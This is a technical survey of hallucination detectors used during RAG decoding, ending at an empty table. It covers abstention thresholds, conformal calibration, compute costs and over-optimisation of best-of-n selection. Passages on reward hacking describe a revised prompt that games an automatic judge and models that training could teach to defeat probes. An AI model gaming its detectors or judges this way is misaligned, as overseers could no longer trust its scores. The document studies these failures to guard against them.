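Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer −c, and a refusal 0. For Llama 3.3 70B, halting at 0.5 is better than never halting when c is above about 0.26. But when c is above about 1, refusing every question is better still, because nearly half of the remaining answers are wrong. A system for high-stakes questions would need a lower threshold or a better detector.

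### How false alarms add up

Ungrounded sentences are rare, so even a fairly good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. At the 9.3% error rate in Wu and colleagues' question-answering data, a detector that catches 70% of ungrounded sentences and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones would raise about 91 false alarms and 65 correct ones per 1,000 sentences. Those detection rates are close to what Obeso and colleagues' best probes achieved on invented details in long closed-book answers, but nobody has measured this exact combination of error rate and detector performance.

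Out of 1,000 sentences, 93 are ungrounded, and the detector flags 65 of them. It also flags 91 of the 907 grounded sentences, so only about 42% of its 156 flags are correct.

Longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of grounded sentences and these errors are independent, a fully grounded answer of ten sentences triggers at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To bring this down to 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of grounded sentences. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain answers, so fewer than 65% of these answers would have one, but some would have several.

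A detector that checks every token needs an even lower false-alarm rate. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied how soon a monitor can react to the first ungrounded token in RAGTruth answers. These answers averaged about 120 tokens, so limiting false alarms to 1% of grounded answers would require a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.01% per token.

Itkin tested detectors at a much looser setting, which allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 grounded tokens. The detectors caught only 21–40% of first errors, and flagged those about 11–31 tokens after they began. Ungrounded passages averaged about 11 tokens, so they had often ended before the alarm.

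One way to react faster is to add up evidence from successive tokens instead of judging each one separately. The CUSUM rule, which engineers use to detect faults in industrial processes, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ)

The score gₜ is positive if token t looks more like ungrounded text and negative if it looks more like grounded text. The program halts when the total, S, passes a chosen limit. A run of tokens that each look slightly ungrounded can therefore trigger a halt, while grounded text brings S back towards zero.

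In Itkin's tests, a simple linear detector that judged tokens separately took 30.8 tokens to flag the errors it caught. A more flexible classifier took 17.9, and adding CUSUM cut its delay by another 4.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring each token better. These detectors used text statistics, entailment scores and token probabilities, so the tests don't show whether hidden-state probes would react faster.

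### Setting the threshold for a whole answer

A builder can avoid the independence assumption by calibrating on whole answers. To limit false alarms, the builder collects fully grounded answers from the system, records the lowest sentence score in each, and sets the threshold so that 5% of these minimum scores fall below it. About 5% of new grounded answers will then trigger an alarm, regardless of how the detector's mistakes cluster. This calibration doesn't measure how many errors the detector misses.

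Conformal calibration limits missed errors instead. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to RAG systems that decide for themselves when to search again. For each of n labelled answers, let Vᵢ be the highest score of any unsupported claim, or −∞ if every claim is supported. Keeping only claims that score above Vᵢ would remove every error from that answer. For a target such as 95%, the method sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

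k = ⌈(n + 1) × target⌉

as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the single worst-judged claim sets the threshold. With a 99% target, k is 31. No such value exists, so the program has to withhold everything. Stricter targets need more labelled answers.

If new answers resemble the labelled ones, all the claims kept in an answer are supported with at least the target probability. Rehman and Yeh filter claims after the model finishes, but a builder can use the same threshold to stop early. Cutting an answer at the first claim that fails the threshold leaves only claims the filter would have kept, so the guarantee still holds. This requires each claim's score to depend only on the text up to the end of that claim. The guarantee doesn't apply if the program rewrites the answer or fetches new documents, unless the labelled answers went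 through the same process.

An empty answer counts as supported, which can make the results look better than they are. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. The last two columns combine the published rates.

| Target | Answers with any content | Share of those fully supported | Fully supported answers per 100 questions | Flawed answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
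| No filter | 100% | 65.3% | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 62 | 17 |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 43 | 8 |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 15 | 2 |

At the 95% target, the system met its guarantee only because most of its answers were empty. Of the answers users would see, 89.1% were fully supported. The 80% target looks more useful. It halved the number of flawed answers and lost only about three good ones per 100 questions, although it kept just 63% of the claims. These figures are rough because the experiment used only 60 questions per dataset, split repeatedly into halves for calibration and testing.

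Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reported the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. At the 95% target, 95.8–97.2% of answers counted as fully supported, but only 9.7–51.4% had any content.

Part of the loss comes from how both studies score claims. They multiply each passage's similarity to a query by its similarity to the claim, then use the highest product. The query is the user's original question in the multi-hop study and the search that first found the passage in the other. An invented repair cost could score well because the passage is about repairs. A better groundedness detector should keep more content at the same target, but neither study tested one.

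The guarantee also depends on the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee failed when new inputs differed from the labelled calibration examples or contained distracting material. Builders should recalibrate after changing the model, the document collection or the kinds of questions the system accepts.

### Deciding before the answer begins

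A system can decline to answer before it generates any text. HalluCana scores the model's hidden state after it has read the prompt, and if the score is too low, the model doesn't start writing. Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) tested this on closed-book biographies in *HALLUCANA*.

If generation starts, HalluCana checks only the points where the next-token distribution has high entropy. It takes the three most likely next tokens, extends each to a total of eight tokens, and applies a second classifier to the last hidden state. It discards any continuation that scores below a threshold and ranks the others by the model's score multiplied by the classifier's score raised to a chosen power. If it discards all three, it writes a full stop.

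With Falcon-7B-Instruct, the full system raised the share of supported claims from 25.4% to 36.0% but reduced the share of prompts answered from 100% to 56.3%. The early check alone raised the share of supported claims to 30.3% and answered 71.7% of prompts. Answers from the full system were nearly as long as before, with 14.4 claims instead of 15.2. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the full system removed more than half of the unsupported claims and about a quarter of the supported ones.

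Checking at every token instead of only at high-entropy points cut the response rate on the development set from 48.6% to 16.4%, but raised the supported share only from 33.7% to 36.4%. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm that vetoes good text. Without the veto, the supported share fell to 25.3%.

The forced full stop can also leave a sentence unfinished. If it came after "roof repairs costing", the user wouldn't see the cost or any sign that it was missing. Cutting the answer back to the end of the previous sentence would be cleaner.

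An early check could be useful in RAG if it predicted whether the retrieved documents answer the question. HalluCana's early classifier would need new training labels to do this, because it learned how often the people, places and other entities in a question appeared together in the model's training data. That frequency indicates what the model can recall, but not what the documents contain.

A program can also keep revising its decision as the answer develops. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does this for reasoning problems by updating an estimate throughout generation and abstaining when the estimate crosses a threshold.

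### Searching again instead of stopping

FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs a search when the drafted text looks doubtful. As *Evolve* (2026) describes it, the model drafts its next sentence and the program checks each token's probability. If any probability falls below a threshold, the program uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the new documents.

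The trigger is a weak indicator of groundedness. Its AUROC averaged about 0.62 in Wu and colleagues' tests. It scored 0.527 on Llama's summaries and 0.463, worse than guessing, on Mistral's descriptions of structured data. Self-RAG, which trains the model to write special tokens that judge how well its output is supported, did little better, averaging 0.627 for Llama and 0.661 for Mistral.

A weak trigger does less damage when it starts a search than when it stops the answer or refuses to give one, because an unnecessary search takes time but doesn't delete good text. Token probability is also better suited to deciding whether the model needs documents. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) has the model draft an answer without documents and searches only if the draft's average token log-probability is too low. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, accuracy without retrieval fell as the method accepted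 less certain drafts.

Later systems have tried to improve the timing of retrieval. DRAGIN (2024) combines entropy with attention patterns, treating attention scattered across the context as another sign of uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) shows cases where DRAGIN searched only after writing several wrong tokens, or never searched. It proposes tracking the trend in entropy to start the search sooner. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses statistics from the model's training data instead of the model's confidence.

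More complex triggers have not reliably done better. In *QuCo-RAG*'s tests with three sizes of the OLMo-2 model, DRAGIN beat FLARE in some comparisons and lost in others. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple uncertainty measures often matched or beat complex systems.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop searching. *HALT* (2026) checks whether the documents cover every step needed to answer the question, regardless of how confident the model seems. A builder could combine this check with a groundedness detector. When a sentence scores badly, the program would search again if the documents lack the necessary information, and otherwise rewrite or cut the sentence.

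## What the method costs in computing and in the quality of the text

Detector-guided decoding makes the model generate text that the user never sees. This adds to the total computation, which limits how many users a machine can serve. It can also increase latency, the time each user waits, and the memory each answer uses. A method can increase one of these much more than another.

### Tokens, waiting time and memory

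With best-of-eight selection and eight-token chunks, the model samples 1,600 tokens to produce a 200-token answer. In each of 25 rounds, it samples eight candidate chunks, or 64 tokens, and the program keeps one chunk.

The effect on latency depends on whether the candidates run in parallel. A graphics processor (GPU) generating a single sequence spends most of each step loading the model's weights, and it can apply those weights to eight sequences in little extra time. Generating the candidates in parallel therefore keeps the number of sequential steps near 200, with 25 short pauses for scoring. But a busy server already processes requests from many users together, and the extra candidates take up capacity that it could have used for other answers.

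Rewriting usually generates fewer tokens than selection but needs more steps, because a retry can't begin until the detector has scored the first attempt. The table compares the methods on the same answer. The rewriting row assumes that five chunks fail once. The FOD row assumes eight sentences of 25 tokens, with the fifth failing. FOD then samples three replacements for the fifth sentence and six versions of each later sentence.

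| Method | Tokens generated | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 200 | 200 |
| Best of eight, in parallel | 1,600 | 200 |
| Best of eight, one at a time | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Rewriting five chunks once | 240 | 240 |
| FOD, samples in parallel | 650 | 225 |

Real sentences vary in length, and each round of FOD's search takes as long as its longest sample. If the six samples range from 15 to 40 tokens, the round takes 40 steps even if the program keeps the shortest. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish sampling whole answers in parallel, which adds only modestly to latency, from beam search, which is slower because its branches have to wait for one another at every step. In this example, chunk selection has 25 such waits and reranking whole answers has one.

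Memory use depends on how the software stores the prompt. For every token, LLaMA-2-7B stores a 4,096-number key and a 4,096-number value in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.5 MB per token, or 0.5 GB for a 1,000-token prompt. The eight candidates' 64 new tokens add only 34 MB if the candidates share the prompt's entries, but the total exceeds 4 GB if the software copies the prompt for each candidate.

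To decide whether a method is worth its cost, Huang and colleagues subtract penalties for tokens and latency from its expected accuracy:

utility = accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × latency

The two λ values reflect how much the operator cares about each drawback. If selection raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, as it did for Llama 2 on XSum, and adds 1,400 tokens per answer, each additional correct answer takes about 14,600 extra tokens. If the gain were only one point, it would take 140,000.

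Huang and colleagues' system chooses a strategy for each question. A small network estimates each strategy's chance of success, and the system also uses the average amount of computation each strategy takes, measured in advance. On mathematics problems, this gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than any fixed strategy they tested. A RAG system could likewise reserve its most computationally demanding search for the questions most likely to need it.

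### What each signal adds

A linear probe adds very little computation. On LLaMA-2-7B it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly seven billion for generating the token. Obeso and colleagues describe the overhead of their probes as negligible, and Chuang and colleagues say the same of the lookback classifier. Most of the extra computation in that method comes from the sampling used with the classifier.

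Obtaining attention weights can be harder than classifying them. With a 1,000-token prompt, LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 heads produce about a million weights for each new token. Many systems compute attention with fused kernels, which combine several steps into one GPU operation to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. These kernels may never store the full set of weights. A builder should therefore check early whether the serving software can return them and how much slower it runs when it does.

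A system can limit this cost by using the fast kernel for the prompt, since the lookback ratio needs weights only for generated tokens. The ratio also needs just two sums per head, so a custom kernel could return those sums instead of every weight. The system could also run the slower attention code in only four layers, with a somewhat weaker detector. When Chuang and colleagues used only layers 13–16, the detector's AUROC on clean spans was 0.812 for summaries and 0.782 for answers to questions, compared with 0.853 and 0.820 for all 32 layers.

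SynCheck measures the documents' influence by making a second prediction for every token without the documents. Measurements on models that describe images give an idea of how much time this can add. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) reports 29.65 milliseconds per token for the LLaVA-1.5 model alone, about 56 for two methods that run the model twice, and 464 for a method that searches over several steps. In *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026), a second pass multiplied latency by more than 1.8 on an RTX 5070 Ti. On another model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the two-pass method took 103.9 milliseconds per token, while a method that read attention and hidden states from the ordinary pass took 75.5.

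The second pass should take somewhat less computation in RAG, because it leaves out the documents and has less text to attend to. Wu and colleagues also point out that it can run in parallel with the first, which reduces the wait but not the computation.

SynCheck also calls its entailment checker once per sentence, including every sentence sampled during a search, so the FOD example in the table would need 26 calls. As a rough guide to the time, Rathmayr and colleagues measured 53 milliseconds per answer on an A100 for a small text model that marks unsupported tokens. At that speed, 26 calls would take about 1.4 seconds one after another, though the program could batch the calls in each round.

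Running detectors side by side adds overhead. Rathmayr and colleagues ran a larger version of this model and an observer model at the same time on two A100s in one machine. The pair took a third longer than the slower model should have taken alone, apparently because both GPUs competed for the host computer's resources.

### Running times of complete systems

The table gives published times for three methods that answer from supplied text. The tasks and hardware differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

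| System | Hardware and year | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback selection, 7B model | A6000 and V100, 2024 | 20–30 s |
| Lookback selection, 13B model | A6000 and V100, 2024 | 40–60 s |
| FOD, 7B models | Two A6000s, 2024 | About 30 s |
| Lookback selection, 7B model, XSum | One A100, 2025 | 18.93 s |
| GAME, 7B model, XSum | One A100, 2025 | 2.69 s |

Wang and colleagues describe GAME as seven times faster than lookback selection. They give no time for greedy decoding, so the comparison doesn't show how much GAME slows the unmodified model. The ratio is also close to eight, the number of candidates lookback selection generated, so part of the gap may come from software that generated them one at a time. Generating them fully in parallel would have taken about as many steps as greedy decoding, although GAME would still need less computation.

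Wu and colleagues estimate that FOD with a single sample would take as long as context-aware decoding, an earlier method that runs the model with and without the documents and amplifies the difference. They say FOD could keep that latency with one GPU per sample, which means six GPUs for one answer at the default setting. More search doesn't reliably improve the text. When they kept more partial answers, Llama generally made fewer claims, possibly because a wider search reaches an ending sooner. Drawing more samples increased the number of claims, but groundedness first fell and then rose.

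Going back can take much less computing if the system does it selectively. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) describes a system that writes image captions and checks each type of object when the model first names it. The system combines a hidden-state probe with a separate question to the same model, such as "Is there a cup in this image?", and goes back if the combined score is poor. On one RTX PRO 6000, captions took 1.07 to 1.50 times as long as with the unmodified model.

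With LLaVA-1.5-7B and a threshold that rejected about 20% of objects, the probe alone increased the time to 1.06 times the original, the question alone to 1.14 times, and both together to 1.18 times. The question adds little time because the model reuses the stored keys and values for the image. A RAG system could do the same for its documents, but it would first have to identify each claim in the text, which is harder than recognising the name of an object.

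Rolling back too short a distance can waste time. In a test on 100 images with LLaVA, a simplified version that always returned to the rejected word needed 543 rollbacks and took 1.34 times as long as plain generation. The full system, which goes back further when errors recur in a sentence, needed 329 rollbacks and took 1.16 times as long. In three other tests with different models and images, the two versions took a similar amount of time.

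### Going back in models with recurrent layers

In an ordinary transformer, the program undoes text by deleting the stored keys and values after the last accepted token. Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep one state of fixed size and overwrite it at every token:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the layer's input for token t and f is its update rule. After 50 tokens, the state blends information from all 50. It has no separate entries for the last eight tokens that the program could delete to recover the state after token 42.

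The program can instead save copies of the recurrent state during generation. Wang and Lai did this for Qwen3.5-9B, which has both recurrent and ordinary attention layers, keeping the recurrent states from the last 16 steps. To return to an earlier step, their program restored the copy from that step and truncated the keys and values in the attention layers. In all 16 test cases, the next 30 tokens were identical to those from ordinary step-by-step generation.

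Rereading the accepted text from the beginning avoids keeping copies but takes extra computation. It also changed the continuation in 3 of the 16 cases. The model reads a prompt in blocks but generates one token at a time, and the two calculations round numbers slightly differently. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the texts then diverge. The rollback is then no longer exact, though the new text isn't necessarily worse.

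A 16-step history covers two eight-token chunks but not a 25-token sentence, so to run FOD on such a model, the program would need to save the state at the start of each sentence. Best-of-eight selection would need eight copies of the recurrent state, because each candidate overwrites its own copy. These copies stay the same size however long the documents are.

### Ratings of overall quality

Chuang and colleagues tested whether lookback selection made Llama 2 7B Chat a worse conversational assistant. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 rate the second reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and similar qualities. For 50 of the conversations, GPT-4o separately rated whether the reply was faithful to the chat history, which took the place of retrieved documents.

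| What chose the chunk | Overall rating | Faithfulness to the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 5.10 | 6.08 |
| Lookback ratio | 5.10 | 6.27 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 5.16 | 5.65 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 4.91 | 5.49 |
| Entailment checker, about 731,000 training examples | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Entailment checker, trained on the team's own labels | 4.99 | 5.72 |

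The unchanged overall rating is good evidence against a large loss of quality. The 0.19 gain in faithfulness is less certain because it comes from one run on 50 conversations.

The other rows show why a system needs ratings for both faithfulness and overall quality. Selection by the layer-24 probe had the highest overall rating but scored 0.43 below greedy decoding on faithfulness. A team that measured only overall quality would have chosen this probe and made replies less faithful to the chat.

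### Whether the gain comes from saying less

FOD's answers contain fewer claims on average, but FOD still beat greedy decoding when Wu and colleagues cut Llama's answers to the same number of sentences. In the same test, it also beat context-aware decoding on all six tasks.

Texts with the same number of sentences can still differ in how much information they contain. "The library reopened after repairs" and "The library reopened in June 2021 after roof repairs" are both one sentence, but the first has fewer details that a checker could reject. A method could therefore score better by producing vaguer text.

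In summarisation, FOD raised Llama's groundedness from 0.716 to 0.770 without reducing the number of claims. Context-aware decoding made as many claims as FOD and reached 0.755, achieving most of the gain without sampling alternatives. On biographies of famous people, however, the number of claims with context-aware decoding rose from 9.5 to 22.4, and groundedness fell from 0.766 to 0.611.

Text can lose meaning even when its length stays the same. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studied repairs to finished answers, gives an example in which a program replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a source sentence about its menu. The new sentence was grounded and the answer stayed the same length, but it no longer covered the ambience. This counted as retained content under every metric in the study.

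In the study, deleting a claim that combined an unsupported date with a supported detail removed both, while a more flexible repair kept the supported detail. But flexible repairs left more unsupported content overall than deletion did, according to the ratings of all three models used as judges. The measured benefit of rewriting over the original answers varied widely by judge. The share of answers with unsupported content fell by 28.4 percentage points in Qwen's ratings, but only 1.5 in Gemma's.

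### Breaks and repetition

Text chosen in chunks can stay grammatical because the model writes every candidate as a continuation of the accepted text. But a chunk can commit the sentence to a detail that the documents lack. For example, "After roof repairs costing" may score well because it contains no invented amount, but every candidate in the next round then has to supply a figure or complete the phrase awkwardly. The program can avoid this by scoring whole sentences, or by going back one chunk when every candidate scores badly.

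A groundedness score is no basis for rejecting a repeated sentence, because the sentence is as grounded as it was the first time.

Wang and Lai use simple rules to catch such faults. After the first rollback in a caption, their program checks each new sentence for non-words, immediate repeats, a stray article or preposition at the end, and the same object listed twice. It also rejects a sentence if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in earlier text. When a sentence fails, the program rolls back from the first faulty word. These checks need no extra model passes. In RAG, the non-word rule might reject unfamiliar names and technical terms, so a builder should add the words in the retrieved documents to the program's word list.

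The main studies of steering with documents contain little evidence about fluency. Chuang and colleagues report only an overall rating from GPT-4, which doesn't separate fluency from other qualities. Wu and colleagues measured groundedness and the number of claims. Wang and colleagues used word overlap with reference summaries to show the damage from strong attention edits, but they measured only correctness for GAME. Grammar scores did fall in the earlier FUDGE experiments, so steering with documents may also reduce fluency. People could test this directly by comparing guided and unguided answers without knowing which is which.

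### When the detector changes the model

A linear probe only reads the model's hidden states, so adding one doesn't change the output unless the program acts on a score. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues improved detection by also training small adapters in the layers before the probe. These adapters change the hidden states the model uses to generate text, so they can alter its answers even if the program never acts on a score.

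To limit the change, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = (1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × KL divergence

Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which SynCheck also uses, compares the adapted model's next-token distribution with the original's. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour but makes detection somewhat worse.

With λ = 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.890 on long closed-book answers, compared with 0.854 for a linear probe without adapters. The average KL divergence was 0.0046, about the size of the change when two equally likely tokens shift to 55% and 45%. GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in 52.8% of comparisons, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was unchanged. A modest penalty therefore preserved the quality of the text and most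 of the improvement in detection, at least without retrieved documents.

Adapters trained without the penalty changed the output much more. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some lightly constrained versions became more likely to express uncertainty instead of inventing an answer. That may be welcome, but it could make a detector-guided system look more effective than it is. A fair test should therefore also run the adapted model without intervention, to separate the adapters' effect from that of the detector-guided interventions.

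## Whether selecting by the detector makes the detector less reliable

Most published accuracy figures for detectors come from text that the detector did not help choose. Detector-guided decoding keeps the text that scores highest, and some of that text scores highly by mistake. A detector that is accurate on ordinary answers could therefore be much less accurate on the answers it helps to produce.

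### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose eight candidate chunks each have a 70% chance of being grounded, and the detector's scores for them differ only through noise, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the program keeps the chunk with the highest score, that score will average about 0.84, but the chunk will still have only a 70% chance of being grounded. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

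In this example the chosen chunk is no worse than a random one, although its inflated score might put it above a threshold. Selection does real damage when some kind of ungrounded text reliably scores high, because that kind of text then becomes more common. Selection doesn't inflate the winning score if the scores are accurate probabilities for the candidates being compared. If 84% of the chunks that score 0.84 at this point in the answer are grounded, a winning chunk that scores 0.84 also has an 84% chance of being grounded.

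The risk also depends on what the system can change:

- **Selecting among samples.** Selection can only make some of the unchanged model's outputs more common and others rarer.
- **Editing activations.** Methods such as GAME change the numbers the detector reads, so the score can rise even if the words don't improve. A builder can guard against this by running the rewritten text through the unedited model and scoring that pass instead.
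- **Training on the score.** Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The changes accumulate and affect every later answer.

Prompt revisions can also overfit to a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automatic judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision in identifying defects hadn't changed. Tuning a RAG prompt or chunk length to raise the detector's score carries the same risk.

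### How far best-of-k can move the text

The KL divergence, which SynCheck uses to compare predictions, can also measure how far selection moves the output away from what the model would have written unaided. It is the average of ln(p/q) over the outputs that selection produces, where p is an output's probability with selection and q is its probability without it. The result is in nats. Zero nats means no change, and one nat means that selection makes the chosen outputs about 2.7 times as likely, on a geometric average.

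For best-of-k, we can calculate the divergence without knowing anything about the detector. Rank every chunk the model might write by its score, and let u be the share of the model's samples that score below a given chunk. As in Iyengar's formula, the other k − 1 samples must all score lower and any of the k can win, so selection multiplies the chunk's probability by k × uᵏ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

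KL = ln k + (k − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u over the winners is −1/k, which gives

KL = ln k − (k − 1)/k

For k = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats. The formula is exact when no two candidates tie and is otherwise an upper bound. If a model's output varies so little that all eight samples are identical, selection doesn't change it.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) extends the analysis to text chosen block by block. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each choice, so the bounds can be added. For an answer of 13 eight-token chunks, or about 100 tokens, the bound is 13 × 1.20, or about 15.7 nats. Choosing the best of n whole answers has the same bound when ln n − (n − 1)/n = 15.7, which makes n about 17 million. The chunk method samples 104 chunks, eight for each of the 13 choices.

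*CoDe* (2025) uses the same sum for steering image generators. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for text chosen in 16-token blocks, and reports approximate bounds that rise from 2.9 nats with two candidates per block to 18.1 with eight and 27.7 with sixteen. Shorter blocks also raise the bound, because the program makes more choices per answer.

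The factor k × uᵏ⁻¹ is never greater than k, so a single best-of-eight choice can make any one kind of mistake at most eight times as common at that point in the text. If one chunk in 1,000 contains an invented detail that always gets the top score, selection raises the rate to about eight in 1,000. Repeated selection is a larger concern because the choices build on one another. After several rounds, the model may be continuing text that it would rarely have written unaided, and the detector may be scoring text unlike its training examples.

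The bound doesn't predict whether selection will fail. In Wahi's example, a score is too high by the same amount for every output, so it still ranks the outputs correctly and selection does no harm with any number of candidates. But a shift of less than one nat can do harm if a common kind of ungrounded text gets the highest scores.

### When more candidates start to hurt

Researchers have studied this problem in more depth for reward models, which score text for general quality. If a system optimises too hard for an imperfect reward model, the score can keep rising while an independent measure of quality peaks and then falls. They call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

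Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the true quality of best-of-n output has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

Errors confined to the highest scores are enough to make quality rise and then fall. Suppose a chunk's chance of being grounded rises steadily with its score, from 50% at the bottom to 97.5% at the 95th percentile, but is only 40% in the top 5% of scores. The table shows how best-of-k would perform with this hypothetical detector.

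| Candidates | Winner comes from the faulty top 5% | Winner is grounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 78% |
| 4 | 19% | 79% |
| 8 | 34% | 75% |
| 16 | 56% | 64% |
| 32 | 81% | 51% |

This detector's AUROC is 0.64, almost the same as in the earlier example with bell-shaped score distributions, where accuracy kept rising as the program drew more candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the score match true quality except at the top of the range, where they reversed the relationship. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a more cautious selection rule achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

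They then tested small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the larger model's score rose and then fell as n increased. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

The cautious rule, called soft best-of-n, chooses a candidate with probability proportional to e raised to the power λ × score. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and with a very large λ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.7. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also analyses this rule when the scores are imperfect.

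To choose k or λ, Khalaf and colleagues use a set of outputs that have both the detector's score and a trusted outside score. Let r(u) be the share of text that is grounded at score percentile u. If quality rises and then falls, the best k is where

∫ r(u) × (1 + k ln u) × uᵏ⁻¹ du = 0

The term 1 + k ln u changes from negative to positive at u = e^(−1/k), which for k = 8 is the 88th percentile. Using slightly more than eight candidates therefore helps only if the text above that percentile, weighted by the formula, is better grounded than the text below it. In the invented example, the faulty top 5% outweighs the good text just below it, so using more than eight candidates lowers accuracy.

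Even a perfect selector gains less and less from each additional candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality follows a bell curve, the best of N samples is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 2.0 for eight candidates and 3.3 for 256. In the invented example, going from eight to 256 candidates would raise the chance of choosing one in the faulty top 5% from 34% to almost 100%. The paper argues for pessimistic selection, in which doubtful scores count for less.

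### What happened when FOD drew more samples

When Wu and colleagues drew more samples in each round of FOD's search, groundedness first fell and then rose. Over-optimisation would typically produce an early gain followed by a loss, so this result gives no sign that SynCheck became less reliable at the larger sample sizes tested. But the result doesn't isolate the detector's reliability, because FOD also stops when no sampled sentence scores at least 0.85. With few samples, the search may stop early and leave a short, well-grounded answer. A few more samples could let it continue into material the model handles less well, which would lower groundedness even if the detector's accuracy stayed the same.

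A better test would cut the answers to the same number of sentences before comparing sample sizes. Wu and colleagues recommend modest numbers of both samples and partial answers.

### Using probes to train the model

The most detailed evidence comes from closed-book answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward came mainly from probes.

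The team used about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted almost five million claims from the model's answers, checked them by web search, and labelled 22.9% of them unsupported. The team trained four small probes on Gemini's labels. One finds claims in the text, and another estimates the probability that each claim is wrong. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the system asks the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The other two probes grade the corrections and retractions, and their scores become the reward.

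During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states without changing what it writes. The original model also checks that each correction is readable and specific, and a penalty discourages the trained model from moving too far from a reference version. Training can teach models to defeat probes, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimisation might eventually overcome these safeguards.

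The complete system sampled 32 versions of each correction, chose one using the probes and inserted it into the answer before the model continued. Gemini's checks found 58% fewer wrong claims in these answers than in the original model's. The table averages the three published runs.

| Measurement | Wrong claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
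| Trained model without inserted corrections | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Same answers, allowing for errors the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Most of the improvement came from how inserted corrections affected the later text. Inserting corrections lowered the original model's count from 17.5 to 13.0 even without training. Prasad and colleagues suggest that seeing corrections in its own answer makes the model more careful. The result supports acting during generation, although they measured it without retrieved documents.

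The trained model did not improve by making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1. Gemini rated the trained model's uncorrected answers better in 50.9% of comparisons, and scores on standard benchmarks were similar to the original's.

#### Best-of-n up to 256 candidates

To test selection separately from training, Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses to each flagged claim from the original model. They took a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then used a score to pick one response of the winning type. The table shows the percentage of detected errors that the chosen response correctly fixed or retracted, as judged by Gemini. The last column uses Gemma's own grades of its responses, from 1 to 10, instead of the probes.

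| Candidates | Bound on divergence (nats) | Chosen by probes | Chosen by Gemma's own grades |
|---|---|---|---|
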